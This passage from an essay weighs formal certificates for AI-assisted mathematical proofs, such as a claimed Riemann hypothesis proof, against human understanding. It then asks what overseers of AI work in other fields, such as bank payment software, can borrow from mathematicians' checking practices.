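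Gamburd accepts certificates as a guard against error but thinks mathematics loses its purpose without understanding. He points out that machines have helped with proofs for decades. In 1976 a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases for the four-colour theorem, but people had devised the strategy and could explain it. He contrasts OpenAI's proof with related work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also used AI. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of that related work to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

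Other mathematicians welcomed the Riemann proof before anyone understood it. Torres reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who compiled the code himself, called it "an historic moment". There is a practical case for this, since many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The certificate turns those results into theorems at once, and mathematicians can use the theorems without understanding the 17 million lines.

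The objection about taking someone's word is also weaker than it sounds. Rubinstein published the scripts he used to check the proof, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check. They have to trust the checking programs and the short statement, but not Alpöge or Anthropic.

Readable proofs can also be hard to check. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it.

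A third group expects understanding to follow later. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) compares a machine's proof to badly organised software. An equivalent proof that is easier to follow may exist, and one could search for it by rewriting the original in terms of known ideas and merging repeated passages. On this view, shorter proofs tend to be easier to understand. Sernau's rewrite of a machine's proof cut more than 99% of the code in five days.

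But length alone is a poor guide. The edition of the Riemann proof meant for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one. The Jacobian counterexample was only three lines long, yet it explained nothing until people added to it. Letovsky acknowledges that there may be criteria besides size.

The two sides partly disagree about what "proof" should mean, but it is more useful for an overseer to ask what they want to do next. A certificate is enough to rely on the result, but not to judge whether the same method would work on a new problem or to notice that the formal statement leaves out something important. Tao's rule that mathematicians shouldn't publish what they can't explain is sensible for journals, but a bank with a certificate for its payment software would be foolish to ignore it because no engineer could explain the proof.

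### What other overseers can and can't copy

The Riemann checks show that people can responsibly accept work they don't understand if the claim is short, exact and already vetted, and if independent programs can check everything else. Some software comes close to this. For example, a bank could ask for a certificate that the money leaving one account always equals the money arriving in another. An engineer would still have to notice that a refund paid to the wrong customer would also meet that condition.

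Certificates also make it easier to plant errors that definitely break a sound argument. In the Jacobian map, a tester could change the 1 in the formula for A to a 2. The determinant would still be −2 at (0, 0, 0), but it would be −108 at (1, 1, 0).

Most decisions that AI systems make or recommend can't be checked this way. Whether a bank can safely stop reviewing refunds under £100 depends on what thieves will do next, and no checker can settle that. The overseer then has to learn from the AI's explanation and also use it to decide whether the AI is right. By contrast, a mathematician who reads a bad explanation of the Riemann proof wastes some time but doesn't come to believe a false theorem.

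The people in these cases were also unusual because, like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas, they were among the best in the world at what they were learning, and many chose the problem because it fascinated them. Nobody tested whether readers of Tao's accounts could rebuild the argument unaided, so we don't know how many could and how many only felt that they could.

Mathematicians can also take ten years to understand the Riemann proof without harm, because the theorem will still be true. An engineer who has to approve a change to the payment software by Friday must decide before anyone has had time to understand the change.
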